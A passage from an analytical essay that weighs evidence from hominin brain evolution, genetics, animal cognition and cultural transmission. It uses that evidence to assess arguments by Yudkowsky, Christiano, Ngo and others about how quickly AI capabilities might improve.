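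Crows and parrots are evidence against equating resources with brain mass. A macaw has more neurons in its pallium than a macaque has in its cortex, in a brain less than a quarter as heavy. Bird neurons are small and tightly packed, and Kaya von Eugen and colleagues found in 2022 that pigeon neurons use about a third as much glucose as typical mammalian ones. Birds evidently evolved another way to reduce the resources each neuron needs, perhaps because heavy heads are a handicap in flight.

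Even so, counting neurons instead of weighing brains doesn't explain everything birds can do. In 2020, Simone Pika and colleagues gave eight young ravens tests designed for apes, which covered skills such as judging quantities and following a person's cues. By four months old, the ravens did about as well overall as adult chimpanzees and orangutans. A chimpanzee's cortex has around 6 to 7 billion neurons, more than five times as many as a raven's pallium. The tests may miss what apes do best, but the result is hard to explain if the number of neurons largely determines ability.

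The bird brain also shows that evolution found more than one workable arrangement. In studies of developing brains published in 2025, Eneritz Rueda-Alaña, Fernando García-Moreno and colleagues found evidence that birds and mammals build similar sensory circuits, but from different starting regions and at different stages of growth. The two groups seem to have evolved these circuits independently. This counts against the idea that a brain as capable as a crow's or a monkey's required one extraordinarily lucky design. It has less bearing on the step from ape to human, which happened only once.

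### How a few mutations can add billions of neurons

Adding neurons takes little new genetic information. Cannell's *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015) points out that the genome can't list every connection in a large brain, so it specifies types of cells and patterns of growth that development repeats, much as a short knitting pattern can be repeated to make a scarf of any length. The main visual area of the human cortex has about 200 million neurons, but Cannell sees no reason to think it needs more genetic instructions than a smaller area does.

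Neurons in the cortex come from progenitor cells, which can divide to make more progenitors or turn into neurons. If all the progenitors went through one more round of doubling before making neurons, the cortex would end up with twice as many neurons. Tripling the number would take the equivalent of only 1.6 extra rounds.

Several genes found only in humans and their extinct relatives affect this process. *ARHGAP11B* began as a partial copy of an older gene about 5 million years ago, and a later change to a single DNA letter altered the protein it makes. In 2015, Marta Florio, Wieland Huttner and colleagues put the gene into mouse embryos. The number of progenitors increased, and folds sometimes appeared in the normally smooth cortex. Michael Heide and colleagues reported in 2020 that the gene also enlarged the cortex of marmoset fetuses. Lei Xing and colleagues found in 2021 that mice with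 the gene kept their larger cortex into adulthood and did better on a test of flexible memory.

Two groups reported similar effects for the *NOTCH2NL* genes in 2018. These genes became active in the human lineage about 3 to 4 million years ago, and they make progenitors turn into neurons later. When researchers removed them from human brain organoids (small clumps of developing brain tissue grown in a dish), the tissue matured sooner and stayed smaller. People with missing or extra copies of the surrounding stretch of DNA tend to have unusually small or large heads, but this is weaker evidence because the stretch contains other genes.

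These experiments support Yudkowsky's claim that size can change quickly. They are also consistent with the views of Herculano-Houzel and Cannell, because the new genes mainly added more neurons of a familiar kind, and a genetic change is not necessarily a better algorithm. *ARHGAP11B* appeared millions of years before hominin brains began to grow quickly, which suggests that no single gene caused the growth.

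The evidence for *TKTL1* is less secure. Its protein differs by one amino acid between Neanderthals and nearly everyone alive today. Anneline Pinson, Huttner and colleagues reported in 2022 that the modern version produced more of one kind of progenitor cell in mice, ferrets and organoids, and inferred that modern humans grew more neurons in the frontal part of the cortex than Neanderthals did. Roberto Herai, Katerina Semendeferi and Alysson Muotri objected in 2023 that some living people carry the older version, which makes it doubtful that the change was essential to modern human brains. No Neanderthal brain has survived, so nobody can settle the matter by counting neurons.

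### Changes in wiring and timing

Other human changes affect how neurons connect. The gene *SRGAP2C* arose by duplication about 2.4 million years ago, not long before the first clear burst of brain growth. It interferes with the gene it was copied from, which makes the connections between neurons mature more slowly and become more numerous. In 2021, Ewoud Schmidt, Franck Polleux and colleagues reported that some neurons in mice with *SRGAP2C* received more input from distant parts of the cortex. The mice were also better at learning to tell textures apart. This is much closer to what Yudkowsky means by a better algorithm, although telling textures apart is a far simpler task than mathematics.

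Comparisons of whole brains support the same conclusion. In people, a thick bundle of fibres links areas at the front and side of the brain that are important for language. In 2008, James Rilling and colleagues used brain scans to show that chimpanzees have a similar bundle, but that its branch into the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain, is far smaller. Researchers infer the paths of fibres in such scans from the movement of water, so they can miss small connections.

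The human genome also contains thousands of short stretches, called human accelerated regions, that barely changed in other mammals but changed quickly in the human line. Many work as switches that raise or lower gene activity. Atreyo Pal, James Noonan and colleagues (2025) traced which genes these regions contact in human and chimpanzee neural stem cells. For 1,590 of the regions, they identified nearly 3,000 target genes shared by both species, many involved in brain development. This suggests that evolution mostly adjusted the activity of existing target genes rather than connecting the switches to new ones.

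In another study from 2025, Jing Liu, Debra Silver and colleagues replaced the mouse version of one such switch, HARE5, with the human version. The mice grew a larger cortex with more neurons, and the activity of different cortical regions became more independent. The researchers attribute this independence to the changes in anatomy. If they are right, a change that adds neurons can also change how the brain works, without a separate change to its wiring instructions.

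Human neurons also take an unusually long time to mature. When Daniele Linaro, Pierre Vanderhaeghen and colleagues transplanted them into newborn mice, the human cells took many months to develop, while the mouse neurons around them took weeks. So at least part of the slow pace comes from inside the cells. Slow maturation gives experience longer to shape the brain, which is how Cannell gets his second factor of three. He counts it as more training, but evolution had to change development to provide it, so a longer childhood doesn't fit well under either "more neurons" or "a better design".

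The brain's supporting cells, which neuron counts leave out, may matter too. In 2013, Xiaoning Han, Maiken Nedergaard and colleagues gave newborn mice human glial progenitor cells, which spread widely through their brains. As adults, these mice learned several tasks faster than mice that had received mouse cells.

Cannell responds to evidence of specialised wiring by arguing that most of the cortex is a general-purpose learner. In an experiment published in 2000, researchers redirected signals from the eyes of young ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, and it developed features typical of visual cortex. Blind people who find their way by echoes use parts of the cortex that normally process vision. If any piece of cortex can learn almost anything, extra cortex is useful without a new design for each task. Readers of Cannell's post objected that the rewired ferrets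 saw less well than normal ones and that the same abilities develop in the same parts of the brain in nearly everyone. Cannell replied that location explains much of this, since the visual area is where signals from the eyes arrive. The ferret experiment shows that cortex is flexible, but not that its learning method or its long-distance connections were already as good in apes as in people.

Together, these experiments make it very likely that hominin evolution changed both the number of neurons and their organisation. But they mostly test one gene at a time, in mice or in organoids that have no body and no experience. Nobody has measured how much any of these changes contributed to human intelligence, let alone whether the later ones were harder for evolution to find.

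### Exceptional people with ordinary-sized brains

Yudkowsky also compares people with one another. John von Neumann was far more productive than the average scientist, and apparently didn't need a brain even twice the average size. Some people have brains 25 per cent larger than average without being superintelligent. So people must be able to differ greatly in ability while differing little in brain size.

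In large studies, brain size explains little of the variation in people's test scores. Gideon Nave and colleagues (2019) found a correlation of 0.19 between brain volume and scores on a reasoning test among more than 13,000 British adults. Volume therefore accounts statistically for less than 4 per cent of the variation in scores (the square of the correlation). Even Yudkowsky's higher figure of 0.3 gives only 9 per cent.

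Brain volume may also be a poor measure of neuron number within a species. Herculano-Houzel mentions preliminary data on rats of the same age in which larger brains did not have more neurons, and she warns against applying the primate rule to individual people. Von Neumann could therefore have had unusually many neurons in an ordinary-sized skull. Still, the most natural reading is that his advantage came from something other than having more neurons.

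A few small improvements in design would not necessarily take evolution, or an AI developer, from an average mind to a von Neumann. Grace (2015) explains why in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, written for the research group AI Impacts. She is answering the related argument that AI will pass quickly through the human range because the slowest and the cleverest people have almost identical brains.

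Grace imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike but have very different top speeds. Someone building a first car might hope that once it matches the slowest of them, a few tweaks will make it as fast as the rest. But the slow ones may be rocket cars with broken fuel tanks. Repairing a tank takes an afternoon because someone has already designed the rocket, but the beginner still has to invent one. Grace adds that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one, yet AI systems did not improve rapidly once they could do more than a dead brain.

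Harmful mutations could produce this kind of variation in people. Suppose damage to a gene arises in one copy out of 100,000 per generation and lowers its bearer's fitness by 1 per cent. Mutation creates faulty copies as fast as selection removes them when about one copy in 1,000 is faulty, which is the mutation rate divided by the loss of fitness. If 5,000 genes matter for the brain and everyone has two copies of each, the average person carries ten faulty copies. By chance alone, some people carry five or fewer and others fifteen or more.

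The numbers are invented, but the calculation shows why Grace thinks human variation reveals little about how hard it is to design a better brain. The spread depends on how often damage arises and how strongly selection removes it. It would be the same whether the next real improvement was imminent or a billion years away. The one exception Grace allows is that the harm done by a single mutation might be closely related to how hard it is to design a slightly better brain.

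Genetic studies suggest that damage is part of the explanation but probably not all of it. In 2023, Chia-Yen Chen and colleagues identified eight genes in which rare, damaging variants noticeably lower adults' cognitive performance. Jeanne Savage, Danielle Posthuma and colleagues had already linked intelligence test scores in 2018 to common variants in 205 regions of the genome, each with a tiny effect. Such common variants are unlikely to be simply damaging mutations that selection hasn't yet removed. Some may involve trade-offs, and others may affect fitness too little for selection to matter.

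Yudkowsky's example therefore supports the claim that brain size isn't the only thing that matters, but it can't show that better designs are easy to find. Von Neumann may have had the same basic brain design as other people, with an unusually good set of genetic variants and few of the faults that most people carry. Evolution had already taken millions of years to produce that design.

### Dividing up the gain

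Suppose ability equals the number of neurons multiplied by the quality of the design, and both start at 1. Hominins then get three times as many neurons and a design twice as good, so ability rises from 1 to 6, a gain of 5. If the neurons come first, they raise ability from 1 to 3 and account for 40 per cent of the gain. If the better design comes first, the same neurons raise ability from 2 to 6 and account for 80 per cent. The neurons' share of the gain therefore depends on the order of the changes, even though the final brain is the same.

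Logarithms remove this problem because they turn multiplication into addition. On a logarithmic scale, the threefold change in neurons accounts for 61 per cent of the total and the twofold change in design for 39 per cent, whichever change comes first. But this works only if ability is a simple product and has a scale on which "six times as able" is meaningful. As far as anyone knows, neither is true for hominins. If a better design helps only above a certain size, or if growth changes the wiring, as HARE5 seems to, logarithms won't give fixed shares either.

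The question of what percentage of human intelligence came from better design probably has no answer, but narrower questions do. For example, how much would an ape's brain gain from three times as many neurons and no other change, and how capable would a brain with human wiring and an ape's neuron count be? Experiments with single genes are a small start on answering these. Each change alone might add little, even though the two together produced a human.

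Yudkowsky gives a good reason to expect this. If hominins had been limited to brains the size of a spider's, each better algorithm would have run on far less hardware and brought a smaller advantage in fitness. If the advantage were a thousandth as large, a mutation's chance of fixation would also fall to a thousandth, and the 875 generations in his earlier example would become 875,000, longer than the time since the split from chimpanzees. With too few neurons, evolution would hardly have found these improvements at all.

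Because neuron count and brain design changed together, we can't use the hominin record to estimate how quickly an AI system would improve if it could rewrite its algorithms but had to keep using the same computers.

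## Rival explanations: stronger selection and culture

Fossils give only the time that hominin brains took to improve, but the gain in any period depends on three quantities:

gain = selection pressure × generations × return on each unit of selection.

Suppose brain size increased by the same amount in two periods of equal length. If selection pressure was ten times stronger in the second period, the gain per unit of pressure must have been a tenth as large. The skulls would look the same if the pressure and the gain per unit of pressure had both stayed constant.

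On one reasonable dating of *Homo erectus*, brain growth sped up from 41 to 60 per cent per million years. This suggests accelerating returns if selection for larger brains stayed constant, but if selection doubled between the two periods, each unit of it produced only 73 per cent as much growth in the second period as in the first. Brains grew very slowly compared with how much they can change from one generation to the next, so net selection for size could have become ten times stronger without coming near any biological limit.

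Some of the human lead over other apes may come from culture rather than better brains, because people inherit knowledge as well as genes.

### From steady pressure to rising pressure

In 2008, Yudkowsky thought that natural selection had not sped up during hominin evolution. His post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* attributes the human lead to a chain of improvements, each of which happened to bring another within reach. He guessed that modelling other minds led to better self-modelling, which made recursion (putting one thought inside another) possible. In his account, recursion then made language possible, and language gave rise to politics.

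Evolution sometimes finds things that make later discoveries easier. Yudkowsky's example is the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins. It could build a far wider range of proteins than cells were making when it evolved, so later mutations could produce many new ones. If hominin brains acquired something similar, a steady search would have produced faster and faster progress.

But he adds that politics increased the selection pressure for outwitting others, which led to sexual selection on wit. So his account of steady pressure includes a rise in pressure. The two mechanisms could easily have worked together, but they have different implications for returns. In a chain of openings, each improvement makes the next one easier to find, whereas rising pressure only makes the next one more valuable, even though it may be getting harder to find.

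By 2013, Yudkowsky thought the selection pressure on intelligence had "almost certainly" increased. He reasoned that as hominins did more interesting things with their brains, their competition depended more on brains. Selection acts on differences between individuals, so it also gets stronger if they start to differ more in a trait that affects fitness. He considered the possibility that selection on brains was a thousand times stronger over the 1.8 million years since *Homo erectus*. At the earlier strength, the same amount of selection would have taken 1.8 billion years, which is longer than animals have existed.

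He accepts that this changes how we should read the fossils. Brain size may have accelerated only because selection grew stronger, with linear returns throughout. He expects returns to look worse when measured against selection than when measured against time. A larger correction of the same kind would turn linear returns into diminishing ones, so he needs a reason to think the correction stops before that point.

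### A floor under each mutation

Yudkowsky's reason is that, according to the fixation formulas, evolution would have stalled if the fitness advantage per mutation had fallen very far. He therefore argues that three things can't all be true: humans are only slightly smarter than chimpanzees, selection on human brains was enormous, and the fitness returns on each mutation diminished strongly. Anyone who expects geneticists to find evidence of enormous selection on brains should therefore expect humans to be vastly smarter than chimpanzees.

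This minimum applies to fitness, but the argument about AI requires one for cognition. A mutation's fitness advantage is s = v × g, where g is how much it improves cognition and v is how much fitness each unit of cognition adds. The table shows what happens if g falls to a tenth of its earlier value, using Yudkowsky's population of 500,000.

| | Fitness per unit of cognition (v) | Cognitive gain per mutation (g) | Advantage (s) | Generations to fixation |
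|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early mutation | 1% | 1 unit | 1% | 2,624 |
| Later mutation, same pressure | 1% | 0.1 units | 0.1% | 26,245 |
| Later mutation, ten times the pressure | 10% | 0.1 units | 1% | 2,624 |

In the last row, evolution proceeds as fast as ever, but it takes ten mutations to gain what one used to bring.

Yudkowsky recognises this possibility but treats it as an exception that occurs where individuals compete for the cleverest mates. A machine working on a scientific problem gets no disproportionate reward for being slightly better. He therefore lowers his estimate of the returns by however much sexual selection contributed, but he thinks only a "baroque" reading of the evidence would give diminishing returns.

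The exception is much wider than he suggests. In this model, v is the selection pressure on intelligence, which he thinks almost certainly rose. Whatever the cause, that rise lowered the floor under cognitive gains by the same factor. Sexual selection, competition for food or status, or a growing stock of useful knowledge could each have raised v. Knowledge could do so because a slightly better learner gains more when there is more to learn. The brain-growth simulations discussed earlier give some support to the role of knowledge but little to competition between individuals, which was absent from the mixture that best matched *Homo sapiens*.

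The formulas also describe a new mutation that starts in one person, but selection often works on variants that are already common. According to *Admixture-enabled selection for rapid adaptive evolution in the Americas*, a new beneficial mutation spreads very slowly at first, but when separated populations meet and have children together, they can bring in useful variants that are already fairly frequent. A new mutation with an advantage of only 0.01 per cent has a 0.02 per cent chance of fixation. If a tenth of the gene copies in a population of 500,000 already carry the variant, it is almost certain to spread, but it would still take about 44,000 generations to go from 10 to 90 per cent.

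A trait that depends on thousands of variants can change without any of them reaching fixation. If each useful variant becomes slightly more common, the average shifts, as it did in the guppies bred for larger brains. The existing variants can't sustain three million years of change, so evolution eventually needs new mutations, and there must be some minimum to how much those help their bearers reproduce. But a minimum reproductive benefit doesn't imply that improvements in thinking stayed the same size.

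### What genomes record

In principle, DNA could show whether selection became stronger. In 2007, the anthropologist John Hawks and colleagues looked for variants surrounded by long stretches of unusually uniform DNA, a sign that a variant has spread too quickly for recombination to break up the DNA around it. They found so many young variants of this kind that they thought adaptive evolution had recently become about a hundred times faster than over most of human evolution.

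Yudkowsky was "shocked" by the claim, but pointed out that many of the changes may concern digesting milk and wheat, or skin colour at different latitudes, rather than intelligence. Hawks and colleagues explained that human populations had grown, and more people means more new mutations. A larger population tries more variants in each generation, even if intelligence is no more useful than before. This extra searching could hide falling returns, as stronger selection could, but a count of years does not include it.

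Researchers can now follow variants directly by sequencing people who lived at different times. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) is the largest such study. Dutchen (2026), in *Massive Ancient-DNA Study Reveals Natural Selection Has Accelerated in Recent Human Evolution*, reports that the study used nearly 16,000 ancient genomes and found selection on hundreds of genes over the last 10,000 years, where earlier work had found only dozens. *Ancient DNA reveals that natural selection has upregulated the immune system* reports that this research identified 479 variants, each with a probability of more than 99 per cent of having been under positive selection. Many of them affect the immune system, which makes sense for people who had begun to live close together and suffer more infections.

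Akbari and colleagues also report shifts of one standard deviation in the polygenic scores for some traits, including a rise in the score for cognitive performance. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many variants on a trait, as measured in people alive today. Over 10,000 years, or about 370 generations, a shift of that size is 0.0027 standard deviations per generation. Brain size grew by only about 0.0001 standard deviations per generation over the last three million years.

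One figure is for a genetic score and the other for skull volume, so the 27-fold difference between them doesn't mean that selection on intelligence became 27 times stronger. Rates measured over short periods also tend to be higher, because increases and decreases partly cancel out over long periods. As Akbari and colleagues point out, the genetic effects used to calculate the scores were estimated in industrial societies. A variant that helps someone do well in a modern school may have spread among early farmers for an unrelated reason, such as better health.

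The same problem affects the comparison between hundreds of recently selected variants and the more distant past. Earlier research had found that new mutations rarely swept through the whole species during human evolution. But many of the recent variants have only changed in frequency, and some of these shifts may reverse when conditions change. A count of variants whose frequency changed will naturally be larger than a count of variants that spread through the whole species. The rarity of complete sweeps also weakens the floor argument, because its formulas describe such sweeps.

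A smaller study shows that a cognition score can rise without everything related to language and thought improving. *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* compares 3,244 West Eurasians who lived between about 18,800 and 150 years ago. Their polygenic score for general cognition rose over time (p = 2.1 × 10⁻¹²). A separate score, based on parts of the genome that changed unusually fast in early human ancestors and that the researchers link to language, stayed flat (p = 0.71). Any selection on those parts of the genome had apparently happened long before this period.

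Both studies cover one region, though farming and cities arose independently in several parts of the world. *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* mentions that limited sampling has hindered large studies. Age is a bigger obstacle. David Reich, who helped lead the large study, told The Debrief that ancient DNA can't be used to study the period between 1 and 2 million years ago, which he considers the most important in human evolution. Much of the argument about brain growth concerns the same period.

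DNA from living people and our closest extinct relatives provides some indirect evidence about older changes. *Analysis of Human Accelerated DNA Regions Using Archaic Hominin Genomes* compares the fast-changing human accelerated regions with the DNA of Neanderthals and Denisovans, an extinct group from Asia. Only 8 per cent of the changes are missing from both, so most are probably older than the split between their ancestors and ours. The changes also tend to cluster in time. We would expect this if selection came in episodes, but also from Yudkowsky's chain of openings, because one change could make the next one useful. Some of the clusters may not reflect selection, since a copying bias that favours certain DNA letters can produce a similar pattern.

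Genetic evidence therefore makes it very plausible that selection pressure changed, and gives no support to the idea that it was constant. But nobody has measured how strongly selection favoured intelligence in *Australopithecus* or *Homo erectus*, so we have no value to put into the equation above.

### What evolution was selecting for

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raises a more basic objection to the evolutionary argument. He thinks that for most of its history, evolution was not selecting for the abilities that later made humans so powerful. Selection made chimpanzees good at surviving as chimpanzees, which overlaps only partly with being good at designing tools, doing science or building on what others know. There may therefore have been simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at these things but that selection would not have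 favoured.

Selection can also shift quickly from ignoring an ability to rewarding it. It rewards individuals, who gain very little by passing knowledge to the next generation, though their group may gain a great deal. Christiano argues that progress tends to be gradual in whatever a search selects for but can be abrupt in everything else. A car maker trying to save fuel might improve efficiency a little every year, then suddenly make its cars much quieter by switching to electric motors. Developers select AI systems for usefulness all along, so he expects usefulness to improve more smoothly than it did in human evolution.

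Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, is only partly convinced. His reply, *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, divides the objection into two claims. The first is that simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture. Ngo gives this a probability of 50 per cent, and later explained that by "simple" he means something that perhaps 100,000 years of moderately strong selection for culture could have produced. The second is that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to AI, and he gives this 30 per cent. If the two claims are independent, the probability that both are true is 15 per cent.

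Ngo considers three reasons why other animals have so little culture, and gives a rough probability that each is the most important:

- Culture isn't very useful to animals with weaker general and social skills (40 per cent). An animal that copies badly gets little from copying.
- Culture would be useful, but selection doesn't favour it directly (45 per cent). Language needs both a speaker and a listener, and listeners may be lied to or may never return the favour.
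- Culture is too complex for such animals to evolve (15 per cent). Human infants learn language with remarkable skill, and that may depend on much older abilities.

Only the explanation about selection fits Christiano's objection well, and Ngo has doubts about it because animals have evolved many kinds of cooperation despite the risk of cheating. Cooperation often started among relatives, and language could have started the same way. Ngo also doubts that AI developers will avoid similar oversights. Researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book about them in 1969. Developers may also train AI systems on whatever is easiest to measure and hope that the skills carry over to other tasks. The abilities they want could then appear as abruptly as human abilities did.

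Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, answered that there must have been simple changes, or humans would not have evolved. He thinks Ngo is wrong to treat the lack of culture in other animals as an oversight. Shah compares evolution to a physics student who learns some abstract algebra late in his studies because he needs it for general relativity, and picks it up quickly because of his background in physics. His ability in algebra jumps, but nobody would say he had spent years trying and failing to learn it. Shah thinks AI would improve gradually even if developers searched as blindly as evolution, as long as they kept selecting for usefulness.

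Ngo proposed a thought experiment in which someone breeds monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation until the monkeys build one. Shah expects the monkeys to improve much more gradually than human ancestors did, at least if the breeder rewards early signs of intelligence and culture. Ngo leans slightly towards expecting a jump similar to the one in human ancestors. They disagree about whether abilities rise smoothly when selection aims at them or whether any search would run into steep rises.

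Shah asks whether a monkey with a little more culture would have more children. The answer probably depends on which part of culture is involved. Some West African chimpanzees learn to crack nuts with stones by watching others. A young chimpanzee that learns this well gets more food, so selection can favour better copying. Teaching takes the teacher's time and mostly benefits someone else, so selection would favour it mainly between relatives. Christiano's objection is stronger for teaching and language than for imitation.

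Others think the human example shows something about the possible designs themselves, regardless of what evolution was selecting for. In a 2021 discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, and that since humans can do far more kinds of things than chimpanzees, some fairly small change to a brain built for a chimpanzee's life must open up many new fields at once. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* similarly argues that evolution takes small steps, so if ability rose quickly, small changes must have brought large gains at that point. A search that aims directly at intelligence would be more likely than evolution to find such changes.

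Yudkowsky is right that the existence of such a design doesn't depend on what evolution was aiming at. But Christiano's objection weakens the argument about slope more than the argument about jumps. If selection for human abilities began late, evolution wasn't searching for them during most of the time since the split from chimpanzees. It may have made quick progress once it started, which mildly supports the view that the search was easy. However, we can't tell whether the returns were falling by the end, because nobody knows when that selection began or how it changed.

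### Children, apes and inherited knowledge

Yudkowsky's reply also assumes that humans can do so many things because their brains differ from chimpanzees' brains, but some of the difference in ability comes from learning what other people have already worked out. This is the other half of Pope's objection to the evolutionary comparison, which he sets out in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*. Humans, unlike other animals, pass on some of their knowledge, so each generation starts further ahead without any genetic change.

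The best-known attempt to separate the two was a 2007 study by Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues. They gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half, who had not been to school and could not read. Some tests were physical, such as following a hidden reward, comparing quantities or choosing a working tool. Others were social, such as copying a solution, following a gaze or understanding what someone was trying to do.

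| | Physical tasks correct | Social tasks correct |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 2½ | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33% |

The children did no better than the chimpanzees on the physical tasks but got about twice as many of the social tasks right. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have special skills for learning from others, rather than simply being more intelligent overall, and that these skills then let them acquire everything else.

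The comparison was uneven because a child of two and a half still has years of brain development ahead, whereas many of the apes were much older. The tests also used human experimenters, whom children may find easier to understand and copy. In 2014, Victoria Wobber, Herrmann and colleagues compared children with chimpanzees and bonobos between the ages of two and four. At two, the children and apes did about equally well on physical tasks. By four, the children had improved and the apes had not. This may be because the children had learned more from the people around them, because their brains were still developing, or both. The equal scores at two and a half therefore can't show that human brains are no better than chimpanzee brains at general reasoning.

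History is clearer evidence that culture accounts for a large share of human power. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, and for much of that time its brain has been as large as it is now. Yet farming, writing and science all appeared in roughly the last 12,000 years. Genetic change may have helped a little, but better brains are unlikely to explain most of the difference between a Stone Age camp and a modern city. If we measure ability by what people can achieve, most of the growth happened after brain size stopped increasing.

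Culture may also have shaped the brain. *Social learning and evolution* (van Schaik and Burkart, 2011) argues that learning from others is more efficient than exploring alone, so animals with more chances to do it should acquire more skills. A brain that learns well then helps the animal recover more of the energy the brain uses. But *When does cultural transmission favour or instead substitute for general intelligence?* (2017) points out that copying can also save an animal from working things out for itself, which could weaken selection for intelligence. Holekamp and Miikkulainen also think the cultural explanation is of limited use, because a good explanation of general intelligence should cover every species that has it. Octopuses, for instance, learn quickly, although most live alone and never meet their parents. So we can't assume that more culture always meant more selection for intelligence,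 even if it did in hominins.

### How better copying builds up

In 2012, Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland simulated how a group builds up knowledge. Its members could invent new skills, improve old ones, combine two into one, or lose a skill by failing to pass it on correctly. Small improvements in the accuracy of copying were enough to make knowledge accumulate. Improving and combining skills mattered less, and inventing new skills hardly mattered.

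A chain of people who each learn a skill from the one before shows why. If each copy succeeds with probability p, the first failure comes after 1/(1 − p) attempts on average. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* gives the example of raising p from 90 to 95 per cent, which increases this number from 10 to 20. The table extends the example to lower and higher values of p.

| Copies that succeed | Improvement | Average length of chain |
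|---|---|---|
| 80% | | 5 |
| 90% | 10 points | 10 |
| 95% | 5 points | 20 |
| 97.5% | 2.5 points | 40 |

Each improvement is half the size of the one before, as with the machines in the opening example, whose total gain can never exceed twenty points. Yet the chain doubles in length each time. Culture could therefore turn sharply diminishing improvements in the brain into steady or accelerating growth in what people know. If so, rapid growth in human achievement is not evidence that better brains stayed easy to find.

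A single chain exaggerates the importance of accuracy, because several people usually learn the same skill. If everyone who has a simple skill shows it to two others, the skill survives as long as copying works more than half the time, so raising accuracy from 90 to 95 per cent makes little difference. The same increase matters much more for skills with many steps. Suppose a skill has ten steps, and learners get each one right 90 per cent of the time. Only 35 per cent of learners get the whole sequence right, so each person passes the skill on to 0.7 others on average and it dies out. With 95 per cent accuracy per step, 60 per cent of learners succeed, so each person passes the skill on to 1.2 others on average and it spreads.

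This threshold is like the k of 1 in a uranium pile, except that each skill has its own. With two learners per person, the longest skill that can survive has 6 steps if learners get each step right 90 per cent of the time, and 13 steps if they get it right 95 per cent of the time. The maximum length roughly doubles, which is a large change but not a leap from no culture to unlimited culture. A bigger leap would need something more, such as short skills that make long ones easier to learn. Language could well have been one of these short skills.

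### Why only one species is left

Yudkowsky also argues from the fact that only one species has such high intelligence. If returns were diminishing, he says, the leader should slow down and others should mostly catch up. For example, complex grammar should have taken evolution much longer to produce than the simple strings of words that linguists call protolanguage, so chimpanzees should have had time to evolve protolanguage while hominins were evolving grammar. Unlike high intelligence, poison is found in millions of species, and none of them is so far ahead that it has taken over.

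Until quite recently, though, *Homo sapiens* was not the only highly intelligent species. When it left Africa within the last 100,000 years, it probably met *Homo erectus* in Asia and Neanderthals in Europe (Gross, 2006, *Clues to Our Past*). Denisovans and the small-brained *Homo floresiensis* were also still alive. Neanderthals had brains at least as large as those of people today, made complex tools and had children with *Homo sapiens*. Several large-brained hominins were therefore alive at once 60,000 years ago, much as Yudkowsky says we should expect if returns were diminishing.

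They were all close relatives, however, so their similarity mainly reflects the evolution they shared, not slower lineages catching up with a faster one. Chimpanzees are a better test of catching up, but only if selection was pushing them in the same direction. Suppose ability rises with the logarithm of cumulative selection, with sharply diminishing returns, and selection on chimpanzees is a thousand times weaker than on the human lineage. Chimpanzees would then always trail by ln(1,000), or 6.9 units, however long both lineages continued. To catch up, they would need as much cumulative selection as the human lineage.

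No other animal has evolved protolanguage in the wild, not even parrots, which can pronounce words. If the early steps towards language were easy and useful, we would expect to find them in at least a few species. So either the early steps are hard, or they do little for the animals that take them. In either case, we can't tell from this whether the later steps were harder still.

Poison is also a poor comparison for intelligence, because it protects a frog but doesn't help it take over the territory of every other poisonous animal. Intelligence and culture helped humans live in almost every climate, hunt almost any large animal and compete with other hominins wherever they lived. A small lead could become a large one if the leading species pushed its rivals out before they could catch up. This could happen whether returns were rising, constant or falling.

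Nobody knows how much our ancestors contributed to the disappearance of the other hominins. Neanderthals lived in small groups, and the climate was unstable. Interbreeding may also have absorbed part of their population, since some of their genes survive in people today. But *Homo sapiens* had spread across most of their range by the time they vanished about 40,000 years ago. If our ancestors contributed much to the disappearance, the gap between humans and the next most intelligent living animal partly reflects which species survived, and it would look much smaller if Neanderthals were still here.

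## Why brains stopped growing

The fossil record can show how hard it was to improve minds, but only up to the human level. Over the past 300,000 years, human brain size seems to have changed little and may have fallen slightly. AI might slow down at about the same point if brains stopped growing because further intelligence had become too hard to produce, but the halt has little bearing on machines if the cause was narrow hips or scarce food.

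Yudkowsky concedes in a footnote that returns may have levelled off recently. He finds it plausible that better thinking now adds so little fitness that brains have come to use less energy overall as their design became more efficient. People may still be as intelligent as before, because a better design can do the same work with less tissue. But on this reading, either intelligence became less useful for having children or extra brain tissue became less useful for intelligence. Only the second would be bad news for AI, and he doesn't say which he thinks is more likely.

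Brain size can stay flat without returns falling, though. In the earlier model of the best brain size, brains grow only when something shifts the balance between benefits and drawbacks, such as richer food or a better design. Otherwise brain size stays the same, however useful intelligence is. The flat stretch is evidence that returns fell only if designs kept improving during it, and nobody knows whether they did.

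### Birth and the mother's energy

Large heads make birth dangerous. Anthropologists have long thought that walking upright favoured narrow hips while growing brains favoured a wide birth canal, a conflict they call the obstetrical dilemma. On this view, humans evolved to be born early as a compromise, while their heads still fit, which would explain why newborns are so helpless. A human newborn's brain is less than 30 per cent of its adult size, compared with about 40 per cent for a newborn chimpanzee's.

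*Metabolic hypothesis for human altriciality* (Dunsworth, Warrener and colleagues, 2012) found little support for this explanation. Human pregnancy lasts 38 to 40 weeks, longer than in any other great ape and 37 days longer than expected for a primate of the mother's weight. Human newborns also have brains 47 per cent larger than those of newborn gorillas. They seem premature only when their brains are compared with the very large ones they will have as adults. When Warrener studied 15 men and women walking and running, hip width did not predict how hard their hip muscles had to work.

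Dunsworth and colleagues also calculated how much room a baby would need if it were born with a brain 40 per cent of its adult size. The brain would measure 640 cm³ instead of 350 to 400 cm³. But volume rises with the cube of width, so the head would be less than 3 cm wider, and women's hips vary by that much.

Some researchers think the mother's energy supply is the real limit on the length of pregnancy. Over months, people can't sustain much more than 2 to 2.5 times the rate at which their bodies use energy at complete rest. Pregnant women reach twice the resting rate by the sixth month, and the fetus's needs keep growing. In their view, birth comes when the mother can't supply any more, at about 2.1 times the resting rate.

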